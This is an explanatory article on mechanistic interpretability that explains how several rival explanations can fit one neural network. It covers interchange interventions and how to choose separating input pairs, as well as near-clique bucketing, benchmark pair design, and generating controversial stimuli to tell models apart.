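# Adversarial Search for Inputs and Interventions That Separate Rival Mechanistic Explanations

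## What a mechanistic explanation claims and why several can fit one network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. A neural network takes in numbers that encode an input (such as an image, a sentence, or a pair of bits), passes them through layers of simple units called neurons, and produces numbers that encode an answer. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds them up, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function before passing on the result. The number it passes on is its activation for that input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation exactly, but can't directly read off a description of the algorithm that a person could follow.

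A mechanistic explanation is a claim about the procedure a network uses. It specifies which algorithm the network runs and which parts of the network carry out each step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where", and gives the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles. One possible explanation is that certain neurons detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last group checks that there are four right angles. Someone who gives this explanation is claiming much more than that the network recognises rectangles.

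Two explanations can contradict each other and still pass the same test. To choose between them, researchers need a separating test, which is an input or a manipulation of the network's activations for which the explanations predict different outcomes.

### Same outputs, different steps

Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if their intermediate steps differ. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms produce any given table of inputs and outputs.

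Bubble sort, for example, walks along a list, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until no swaps are needed. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them, always taking the smaller of the two front elements. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, bubble sort holds 3, 2, 1, 4 after its first pass, while mergesort holds 3, 4, 1, 2 once it has sorted the halves. Both sort this and every other list correctly, so nobody could tell them apart from their inputs and final outputs alone.

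Intervening partway through the run does tell the two programs apart. Suppose we stop each program at the point just described and write the original list, 4, 3, 2, 1, back into its memory. Bubble sort keeps swapping and still ends with 1, 2, 3, 4. Mergesort has only the merging step left, which relies on sorted halves, so it produces 2, 1, 4, 3.

There is no agreed standard for how much two procedures must differ to count as different algorithms. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) distinguishes levels, with many programs able to express one algorithm (two versions of quicksort, say) and many algorithms able to compute one function. But where to draw the line between programs and algorithms is partly a choice, and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) describes cases in which people can reasonably disagree. Whether two algorithms differ also depends on the level of detail. In *Causal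 Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) write bubble sort as a set of variables that record every comparison and every partly sorted list. They then discard the comparisons, and after that the partly sorted lists, until only a map from unsorted to sorted lists remains. At that last level, bubble sort and mergesort are the same. So a claim that two explanations conflict makes sense only when both are given at the same level of detail.

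### Circuits, high-level models and alignments

Researchers write the "what" of an explanation as a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables. The "where" is an alignment, which assigns each variable to the part of the network's activations that carries it. Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check completely. Given two pairs of shapes, the task is to decide whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to work this way. The alignment assigns the first variable to four neurons of the first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and the second variable to the other four.

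A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to find an explanation. In "where-then-what" work, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. In "what-then-where" work, they start from a candidate algorithm and look for an alignment between it and the network.

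To find out whether a component matters, researchers replace its activation with something else, which they call ablation. The replacement may be zero, or an average, or the activation the component has on another input drawn from the data. Using another input's activation is resampling ablation, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%. Giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly vary from question to question. The model needs the signal to be there, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries anything about the particular question. (Causal scrubbing, a test of whole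 explanations, applies resampling throughout the network.)

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests an alignment directly. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activations in one place with the values they take on a source input. The experimenter then makes the corresponding replacement in the high-level model and compares its output with the network's.

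In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers correctly, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum in a hidden neuron, and then adds the third. For the base input [1, 3, 5], the stored sum would be 4 and the output is 9. For the source input [4, 5, 6], the stored sum would be 9. If the hypothesis is correct, running the network on the base input with the hidden neuron's value replaced by its value from the source input should give 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is therefore one piece of evidence for the hypothesis.

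A rival hypothesis is that the neuron stores the sum of the second and third numbers. This explanation fits ordinary inputs equally well, because the total is the same whichever two numbers are added first. After the swap, however, it predicts 1 + 11 = 12. If the neuron does not affect the sum, the output stays at 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. In the version that Méloux and colleagues use, each high-level variable gets its own score. For a network $N$, a high-level model $A$ with variable $A_k$, and an alignment $\tau$ that places $A_k$ on the neurons $V_k$,

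$$\mathrm{IIA}(N, A, A_k, \tau) = \frac{1}{|I|^2} \sum_{b \in I} \sum_{s \in I} \mathbb{1}\left[\,A_{b \leftarrow s}(A_k) = N_{b \leftarrow s}(V_k)\,\right]$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $A_{b \leftarrow s}(A_k)$ is the high-level model's output on $b$ when $A_k$ is set to the value it takes on $s$, and $N_{b \leftarrow s}(V_k)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $V_k$ is set in the same way. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Two binary variables give four possible inputs, so the score averages over 16 base-source pairs. When there are too many inputs to enumerate, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

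If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, IIA is stricter, and a network can have perfect accuracy without perfect IIA.

Interchange interventions also show that trained networks can behave alike but differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The paper then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the odd-or-even answer in each network, counting a set as sufficient if copying its activations from another run transferred that run's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

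### Every explanation of a very small network

Those networks differ internally. The more awkward finding is that a single network can have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. This definition excludes the harmless cases, in which two explanations describe different behaviours or the same behaviour at different levels of detail.

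They then looked for incompatible explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Computing XOR requires at least one intermediate step. For instance, a network might compute "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1" and then combine them, but there are other ways.

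They started from circuits, enumerating every sub-network and running each one alone with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 computed XOR without error. For each of the 85 circuits, they went through the neurons layer by layer, looking for logic gates whose values fit the observed activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

Starting from algorithms, they took just two candidate formulas for XOR, tried every placement of the intermediate steps on subsets of neurons, and scored each placement by IIA. This gave 159 perfect minimal mappings. They call an alignment a mapping; a perfect one has an IIA of 1, and the minimal condition excludes mappings already covered by a broader one. Both formulas had perfect mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique. Most of the 45,702 explanations from the two searches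 are incompatible with one another.

Repeating the exercise with other random starting weights, and with XOR and other logic gates as targets, they found that larger networks have far more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median count rose as follows:

| Search | Median at width 2 | Median at width 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits, then interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
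| Algorithms, then perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the denser circuits to keep the search feasible. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Giving a network more tasks has the opposite effect. When the researchers held the width at three and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. They had expected a decrease because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity and may use a smaller part of itself for each one. The result is mildly encouraging for people who work on large models, which perform many tasks at once, though extrapolating from six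 logic gates to a language model would be risky.

Imperfect training doesn't seem to be the reason several explanations fit. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit and left the number of mappings per algorithm about the same. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations. The effect also extends beyond two-bit inputs. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

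### What the enumeration tested

"Exhaustive" here means the search covered every candidate within its limits. The tests applied to each candidate were fairly mild and differed between the two searches.

A circuit passed if it could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. A circuit can pass this test even if the intact network doesn't rely on it.

An interpretation passed if its gates were consistent with the activations on the task's inputs, with no intervention at all. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and the list shows how easily rivals arise under this rule. Two of the 24 agree about every neuron except the output. Call the two neurons just before the output H and K. Read as 0 or 1, they behave like this:

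| Network inputs | H | K | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no input produces this | 0 | 0 | ? |

Under one interpretation the output neuron computes "not H", and under the other it computes "K and not H". Both fit the rows that occur. They differ only in the last row, which does not occur, where H and K are both 0 and "not H" gives 1 while "K and not H" gives 0. A single interchange intervention would create that row by running the circuit on input (0, 1), where H is 0, and copying in the value of K from input (1, 1), where K is also 0. The search for interpretations doesn't include this step, so it counts both.

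The whole list of 24 has this structure, with six ways of dividing the activations into zeros and ones, each with four sets of gate labels that differ only on combinations no input produces. This is only one circuit, and the other counts may break down differently, but the same ambiguity will appear wherever the inner neurons never take some combination of values. Much of the very large circuit-first totals could therefore come from the leniency of the test.

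The mappings are harder to dismiss because they survived interventions, but some of the differences between them are only verbal. In the second network, four of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues tried had perfect mappings, twelve in all. One formula puts "not both" on a neuron where another puts "both", and "at least one" where the other puts "neither". These two explanations swap the names of 0 and 1 and predict the same result for every interchange intervention. The disagreement about location is more than verbal, because "at least one" can be assigned to either of two neurons with an IIA of 1 each time.

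Even the IIA test scored only one high-level variable at a time, so it left out joint interventions, which change two or more variables in the same run. In the shape-matching example, Geiger and colleagues count 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for interventions on one variable, but 81³ = 531,441 for interventions on both variables with separate sources. Méloux and colleagues also scored each candidate against the network separately and did not look for interventions on which two passing candidates disagree.

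### Two readings

When several incompatible explanations have passed every test so far, the network may support them all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for a network with several pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour by itself. In the simplest case, the input reaches two components, A and B, and the output is "A or B". A circuit through A alone reproduces the behaviour, and so does a circuit through B alone. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't decide between them.

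Something similar happens in real language models. Yavuz gave three small models questions that take two steps to answer, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the one-step question into the model's run on the two-step question often moved its preference from the final answer to the intermediate one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two subsets that shared no neurons each had it too.

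The other possibility is that the network works in only one of the ways proposed, and the tests are too weak to show which. Tests don't distinguish the interpretations "not H" and "K and not H" until someone forces H and K to 0 together. Nor do they distinguish the two hypotheses about the adding network if the experimenter picks [2, 7, 6] as the source for the base [1, 3, 5]. The first hypothesis predicts 9 + 5 and the second predicts 1 + 13, which both equal 14.

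Evidence from larger models doesn't consistently favour one reading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure but largely worked on one another's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They argue that the extraction method draws from a set of equally valid circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also tested its circuits functionally, but found that they were not interchangeable.

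The tests already run can't decide the matter, because both readings predict exactly what those tests found, namely that every candidate passes. Repeating them on more data doesn't help either. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that when causal models agree on everything a given source of observations can produce but differ under intervention, no quantity of those observations removes the risk of choosing a wrong one. Simplicity is a weak guide too. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. (Some philosophers would keep several explanations as long as each is useful, but that is a view about what explanations are for, and it leaves open what the network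 does.)

Only a test on which the candidate explanations make different predictions can add information. In the "A or B" network, the experimenter can set A to 0 while the input is 1. If the behaviour ran through A alone, the output would drop to 0. It stays at 1, and does so again when the experimenter sets B to 0 instead. Both single-pathway explanations therefore fail, leaving a fuller explanation that includes both pathways. For H and K, the equivalent test would rule out only one of the two gates. Before the intervention, the two cases look the same because each has a pair of explanations with perfect scores.

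## Choosing pairs of inputs on which two explanations conflict

Once two explanations are precise enough to make predictions, researchers can look for a test that separates them by listing possible interventions and comparing the outputs that the explanations predict for each one. This search doesn't require running the network.

### The set of separating tests

Let $Q$ be the set of interventions the experimenter can run. For an intervention $q$, write $A(q)$ for the output that explanation A predicts and $B(q)$ for the output that explanation B predicts. The separating tests are the interventions on which the predictions differ:

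$$W_{AB} = \{\, q \in Q : A(q) \neq B(q) \,\}$$

Khanzadeh and colleagues define the same set for causal models in general. They pair each intervention with a list of the variables the experimenter reads afterwards, because two models can differ in an intermediate variable and still produce the same output. They also give each intervention a cost, and can sometimes prove that no separating test remains below a given cost. Statisticians were already designing experiments to discriminate between models in the 1960s, and programmers use differential testing to look for inputs on which two implementations disagree.

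Whether $W_{AB}$ is empty depends on $Q$. If $Q$ contains only ordinary inputs, no test in it can separate extensionally equivalent explanations, as with the two sorting programs. Adding interchange interventions to $Q$ often provides tests that can.

Comparing $A(q)$ with $B(q)$ makes sense only if $q$ is the same physical change to the network for both explanations, such as "copy the activations at this site from the source run into the base run". Each explanation's alignment translates that change into a change to its own high-level variables. Geiger and colleagues note that this translation is defined only for activations that some input produces. If an experimenter fills the site with arbitrary numbers, neither explanation yields a prediction.

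The proponent of an explanation must also commit to predictions about sites the explanation doesn't use. If B has no variables at A's site, the natural prediction is that a swap there won't change the output. Unless B's proponent makes a prediction about that site, no test there can count against B.

### A worked example with 64 pairs

Suppose a network takes three true-or-false values and computes

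$$y = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The formula $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$ gives the same answer on all eight inputs. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a language model on this function and asked which of the two formulas it uses. To see how a separating test would work, suppose the two explanations disagree about what one site in the network holds:

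- Under A, the site holds $o_1 \land o_2$, and the network then computes "site or $o_3$".
- Under B, the site holds $o_1 \lor o_3$, and the network then computes "site and ($o_2 \lor o_3$)".

No input separates A from B. If we copy the site's activations from a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, A predicts the output $(s_1 \land s_2) \lor b_3$, and B predicts $(s_1 \lor s_3) \land (b_2 \lor b_3)$.

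A and B conflict on the pair with base (0, 0, 1), for which the network normally outputs 1, and source (0, 0, 0). Under A, the site holds 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1 after the swap. Under B, the swap changes the site from 1 to 0, and the output drops to 0.

Eight bases and eight sources make 64 ordered pairs, counting those in which base and source are the same. The explanations conflict on 20 of them:

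| Base | Source | A predicts | B predicts | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $o_3$ true | $o_1$ and $o_3$ both false | 1 | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| $o_2$ and $o_3$ both false | $o_1$ and $o_2$ both true | 1 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| $o_2$ true, $o_3$ false | $o_1$ or $o_3$ true, but $o_1 \land o_2$ false | 0 | 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Some reasonable-looking ways of choosing pairs miss all 20 conflicting pairs. If $o_3$ is true in both inputs, A and B both predict 1, so they never conflict. They also never conflict when base and source differ only in $o_1$. Using only such pairs is an easy mistake to make, because both explanations imply that the site depends on $o_1$, and changing one thing at a time is usually good practice. The explanations conflict on 2 of the 8 pairs that differ only in $o_2$ and on 3 of the 8 that differ only in $o_3$.

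Swapping base and source removes the conflict in 10 of the 20 cases. For example, A and B conflict when the base is (0, 0, 1) and the source is (0, 0, 0), but both predict 0 when the two are swapped.

### What an average over pairs hides

Suppose A is true and a researcher tests B on random pairs. B's prediction is right on the 44 pairs where it matches A's and wrong on the other 20, so B gets an IIA of 44/64, or 69%, but would get 0% on the separating pairs alone.

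B's score of 69% is lower than it would get at a site that has no effect on the output. Swaps at such a site leave the network's ordinary answer to the base input unchanged, and that answer matches A's prediction on 81% of the 64 pairs and B's on 75%. Without this baseline, a reader might take 69% to mean that B is a decent approximation.

The score also depends on the choice of inputs. If $o_3$ were true in 90% of inputs instead of half, B's IIA would rise to about 91%, even with the same network and false explanation. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of IIA allows for this because it averages over whatever probability distribution of interventions the experimenter picks. Méloux and colleagues' formula uses equal weighting, which is one choice among many. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*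 that the theory of causal abstraction leaves open which interventions to test.

There is a simple formula for how much the average can reveal. Let $D$ be the share of tested pairs on which A and B conflict. Among those conflicting pairs, let $a$ be the share where the network's output matches A's prediction and $b$ the share where it matches B's. The explanations earn identical marks everywhere else, so

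$$\mathrm{IIA}(A) - \mathrm{IIA}(B) = D\,(a - b)$$

The gap cannot exceed $D$. If the explanations conflict on 2% of the tested pairs, the wrong one scores within two percentage points of the right one however many pairs the researcher draws, and a little noise in the network can make their scores look equal.

The size of $D$ depends heavily on the task. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small (a 12-layer language model) to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and compared explanations in which the model starts by adding the first two numbers, the last two, or the first and third. If the numbers are drawn uniformly, "first two" and "last two" predict different totals on about 93% of random pairs, so random pairs work well. With a yes-or-no output, explanations often agree by chance, and random pairs separate them much less effectively.

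### Finding the conflicts and running them

The search itself is short:

1. List every base-source pair, or sample pairs if there are too many. Leave out inputs that the network gets wrong, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against an explanation.
2. Compute what each explanation predicts for each pair, using only the high-level models.
3. Keep the pairs on which the predictions differ.
4. Run those swaps on the network, and record whether each output matches A, B or neither.

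The second step takes little compute because the high-level models are tiny, so a researcher can check millions of pairs and run the network on just a few. Random sampling can miss conflicts when they are rare. If the explanations conflict on one pair in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand pairs has a 37% chance of containing no conflicts. Running the network on some pairs where A and B agree is also useful. The results can't favor one explanation over the other, but a wrong prediction counts against both.

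When the output is yes or no, each separating pair has to match one of the two explanations, so if neither is right, the pairs are split between them. In the worked example, A matches the output on all 20 separating pairs if A is true and on none if B is true. If the site has no effect, A matches 12 and B matches 8. A researcher who sees 12 to 8 should doubt both explanations instead of accepting A.

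A network with more possible outputs can produce an answer that nobody predicted. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied a language model that names the largest of several two-digit numbers, and sorted its answers after each intervention into several expected kinds plus "other". In one case the two inputs were (99, 61) and (12, 61), for which the correct answers are 99 and 61 respectively. After the intervention the model answered 12, which is correct for neither input.

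Unpredicted answers can show what an explanation is missing. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how language models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after reading a list of who loves what. In the prevailing, positional explanation, the model determines that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the food from the fourth clause. The paper added two rivals. In the lexical explanation, the model finds the clause that contains Tim. In the reflexive explanation, it has already stored a pointer directly to the answer.

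They then built pairs of inputs for which each explanation predicts a different word:

- The base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim.
- The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann.

The experimenter copies the activations at the last word of the question from the source run into the base run. This swap distinguishes four possibilities. If the activations carry a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second clause of the base. If they carry the name Ann, it should answer "ale". If they carry a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

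With 20 clauses in the list, the positional explanation worked well for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Some of the evidence for it had come from lists of two or three clauses, which have at most one middle position. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three explanations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled these "mixed" and found that they clustered around the position that the positional explanation predicted, suggesting that the model's positional signal was imprecise. They therefore built a combined model with a spread-out positional signal and two sharp signals for the other mechanisms.

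The combined model's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The prevailing explanation scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 of a uniform guess. This comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of the new mechanisms, because the prevailing explanation had to put all its probability on one position. A positional signal that may spread out scores between 0.69 and 0.84 by itself, depending on which word the question asks for. Letting the signal spread therefore closes a good part of the gap to a perfect match, and adding the two extra mechanisms closes most of the rest.

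The pairs also could not distinguish a copied pointer to "pie" from a copied answer "pie", because both predict the same output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the base. A copied answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. Copying at the layer they had been testing did not produce "cod". Copying one layer later did, which rules out the possibility that the model never outputs words missing from its text.

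### Sorting inputs by where an explanation works

In that study, the researchers found the weak spot by inspecting results position by position. Puyin and colleagues offer a way to find such weak spots without knowing what to look for.

One method starts with an explanation whose interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is middling and a sample of inputs that the network answers correctly. For each pair of inputs, it runs the interchange intervention in both directions and connects the two inputs if both outputs match the explanation's predictions. The resulting interchangeability graph shows where the explanation works. Within a clique, a group of inputs that are all connected to each other, the explanation never fails.

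Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, and a few stray failures would break up an otherwise good group. The method therefore searches for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group densest. The largest group becomes a "target bucket", and after one or more rounds everything left over goes into another bucket. The last step is to train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the boundary probably isn't an accident of the sample.

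#### The logic task

Their first test used the formula from the worked example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sequences of six symbols, where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ each record whether a particular pair of symbols match or differ. The training data contained only sequences and answers, and the model reached 99.7% accuracy.

They deliberately began with a poor explanation, whose only variable was the final answer. To find where the network might represent this variable, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations so that swapping values along it gives the predicted outputs. At one site midway through the network, this gave an IIA of about 0.78. At that site, $o_1 \land o_2$ was false throughout one bucket and true throughout the other.

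The split makes sense if the site holds $o_3$. When $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, the final answer equals $o_3$, so a site that carries $o_3$ looks exactly like one that carries the answer. Across random pairs, such a site would score 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

The split pointed to a missing variable, $o_1 \land o_2$. When the researchers added it and searched again, they found one site that carried it almost perfectly and an earlier site that carried it only partly. When they bucketed the earlier site, the inputs split by $o_1$. In two rounds, they had gone from a single variable to the full formula, $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$.

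Puyin and colleagues conclude that the network uses this formula and not its rival. The near-perfect score for $o_1 \land o_2$ is good evidence about that site, since A would score only 69% on random pairs if the site behaved as B predicts. It's weaker evidence about the whole network, because a network that computed the answer both ways would also have passed. Their published alignment maps cover $o_1$, $o_2$, $o_3$ and $o_1 \land o_2$, but not the rival's variables, $o_1 \lor o_3$ and $o_2 \lor o_3$. Searching for those variables, and then running separating pairs at the best site for each, would address this.

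#### Entity binding and factual recall

In the second test, Puyin and colleagues returned to the positional explanation, using Gemma-2-2B-Instruct (a small Google model) and lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer". They ran roughly 262,000 swaps, covering all pairs of 512 prompts. Only 24% of the possible connections existed. The target bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, the same pattern Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand.

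A rule based only on clause number selected a set of new inputs with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of pairs were interchangeable in both directions. For the set selected by a classifier that used features of the model's activations, the figures were 98% and 97%. So something besides clause number affects whether the positional explanation works, though these results don't identify it.

The third test used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and facts about cities. The researchers trained an alignment to carry the language people speak in a city while leaving its country, continent and other attributes unchanged. On held-out pairs its IIA was 14.3%, and only about 10% of the possible connections existed. Bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a remainder with very low IIA.

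The 98% is weaker evidence than it appears. If both cities are English-speaking, the explanation predicts that the swap changes nothing, and a site unrelated to language would also pass. One of the logic task's buckets has the same problem, because the final answer is true whenever $o_1 \land o_2$ is true. The entity-binding bucket provides better evidence because it includes swaps between different clauses, which have to change the answer. Before taking a good bucket as support for an explanation, one should check for how many of its pairs the explanation predicts a change.

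A false explanation can also agree with the true one throughout a good bucket. In the worked example, if A is true, B's predictions are still all correct for swaps among inputs where $o_3$ is true, which make up half of all inputs. A researcher who bucketed B's results could easily wrongly conclude that the network works as B describes on those inputs. A researcher who has a rival explanation can quickly check whether any pairs in the bucket are separating tests. Puyin and colleagues also list as limits that the method needs a candidate explanation to start from and that they tried it mainly on explanations with one variable.

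### How benchmarks choose their pairs

Most researchers use the pairs that come with a benchmark rather than designing new ones for each dispute. The most developed example is *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built it around pairs chosen separately for each task, and they warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases.

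For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark tests whether a site holds the position of the right option or its letter. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, and the right option in the source is the second. If the source uses the same letters, both explanations predict "B" after the swap, so the benchmark also includes pairs with different letters. If the source's second option is labeled K, a site that holds the position should produce "B", and one that holds the letter should produce "K". On Gemma-2, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 93% for the position at the best layer, while swapping the whole activation vector reached at most 77%.

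In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units carry a 1 into the tens. A random swap of this variable should change the answer only about half the time, so a site with no effect would score around 50%. Mueller and colleagues make half the pairs random and choose the other half so that the answer must change, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. That should lower the score of an ineffective site to about 25%. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later measured 26% for randomly chosen directions in the activations. Distributed alignment search averages 54% on Llama-3.1, which is a faint but real signal against that baseline. On purely random pairs, that signal would have been hard to distinguish from no effect.

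The benchmark's questions about cities guard against the opposite error. The answer should change for the half that ask about the attribute the experimenter is swapping, and stay the same for the rest. Copying the whole activation vector swaps every attribute at once, so it scores only about 50% on average.

Each input in the benchmark has a fixed partner, which makes scores from different methods comparable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark and kept this pairing. Fixing the pairs also determines in advance which rival explanations the benchmark can separate. If someone later proposes an explanation that agrees with the favoured one on every pair, both will get the same score, and separating them will require new pairs.

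How much the choice of pairs matters seems to depend on what the researcher wants from them. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that the choice of replacement input matters for finding circuits. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four ways of constructing the second input for ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, and found that the choice affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they revealed.

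Muratore and Mathis measured how much hand-picked pairs contribute when training an alignment. On the multiple-choice task, they kept the same inputs but shuffled which source went with which base. This lowered IIA from 91.40% to 90.06% when they trained on the intended answers, and by 0.07 points when they trained on the model's own answers. Drawing sources from a narrower pool lowered IIA by 5.63 points.

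That result is useful for training an alignment, but it doesn't make random pairs good enough for choosing between explanations. In a multiple-choice task where the letters vary from question to question, most random pairs separate position from letter, so careful pairing adds little. In the logic task, however, more than two-thirds of random pairs don't separate any of the explanations.

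## Searching for inputs that break an explanation

Inputs made of three true-or-false values form only 64 pairs, so a researcher can check every one. Text and images allow far too many pairs to check. A vocabulary of 29,157 words gives about 5 × 10³⁵ eight-word sequences. Random samples can miss rare conflicts, so researchers define a score that is high for the inputs they want and run a program to search for high-scoring inputs.

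The score can reward disagreement between two explanations, or it can reward error, the gap between what one explanation predicts and what the network does. An input that one explanation gets wrong separates it from every rival that gets that input right.

### Building images that two models classify differently

A widely applicable score for conflict comes from research on human vision. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared several image classifiers as models of how people recognise handwritten digits. Accurate classifiers agree about almost every ordinary digit, so testing them on ordinary digits does little to show which one is most like a person. The researchers therefore generated images that the classifiers disagree about.

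Their search starts with two classifiers, A and B, a target class for each (say, 7 for A and 3 for B), and an image of random noise. It then tries to maximise the image's controversiality:

$$c(x) = \min\{\, p_A(y_a \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x) \,\}$$

Here $p_A(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that A assigns to its target class $y_a$ for the image $x$, and $p_B(y_b \mid x)$ is the probability that B assigns to its own target class $y_b$. The score is the smaller of the two, so it is high only when both classifiers are confident in their targets. If A assigns a probability of 0.95 to 7 but B assigns only 0.10 to 3, the score is 0.10.

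This formula assumes that a classifier can't be confident in two classes at once. That holds when the probabilities have to add up to 1, but some classifiers rate each class separately and can report both a 7 and a 3 in the same image. For these, Golan and colleagues used four terms:

$$c(x) = \min\{\, p_A(y_a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(y_b \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(y_a \mid x) \,\}$$

Suppose both classifiers assign a 95% probability to an image containing a 7 and a 95% probability to it containing a 3. Their outputs agree completely, but the first formula gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.05.

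The program raises the score by gradient ascent. It calculates how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Because the score is the minimum of four terms, it depends on only one of them at a time. The program therefore maximizes a smooth approximation that depends on all four, and brings it closer to the true minimum in stages. If the search succeeds, the result is an image that A confidently classifies as a 7 and B as a 3.

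The search can also get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the image raises the score even though better images exist. When a score stayed below 0.85, Golan and colleagues started again from different noise, up to five times. Some combinations of classifiers and digits still didn't reach the required 0.75. You can't tell from a low final score alone whether the search got stuck or the two classifiers assign exactly the same images to the two classes.

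A successful image, however, always counts against at least one classifier. A predicts that people will see a 7 and no 3, and B predicts a 3 and no 7, so no human response can match both. If people see neither digit, both classifiers are wrong. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer during the search. This is an advantage over ordinary adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which usually require the researcher to assume that the alteration left the right answer unchanged.

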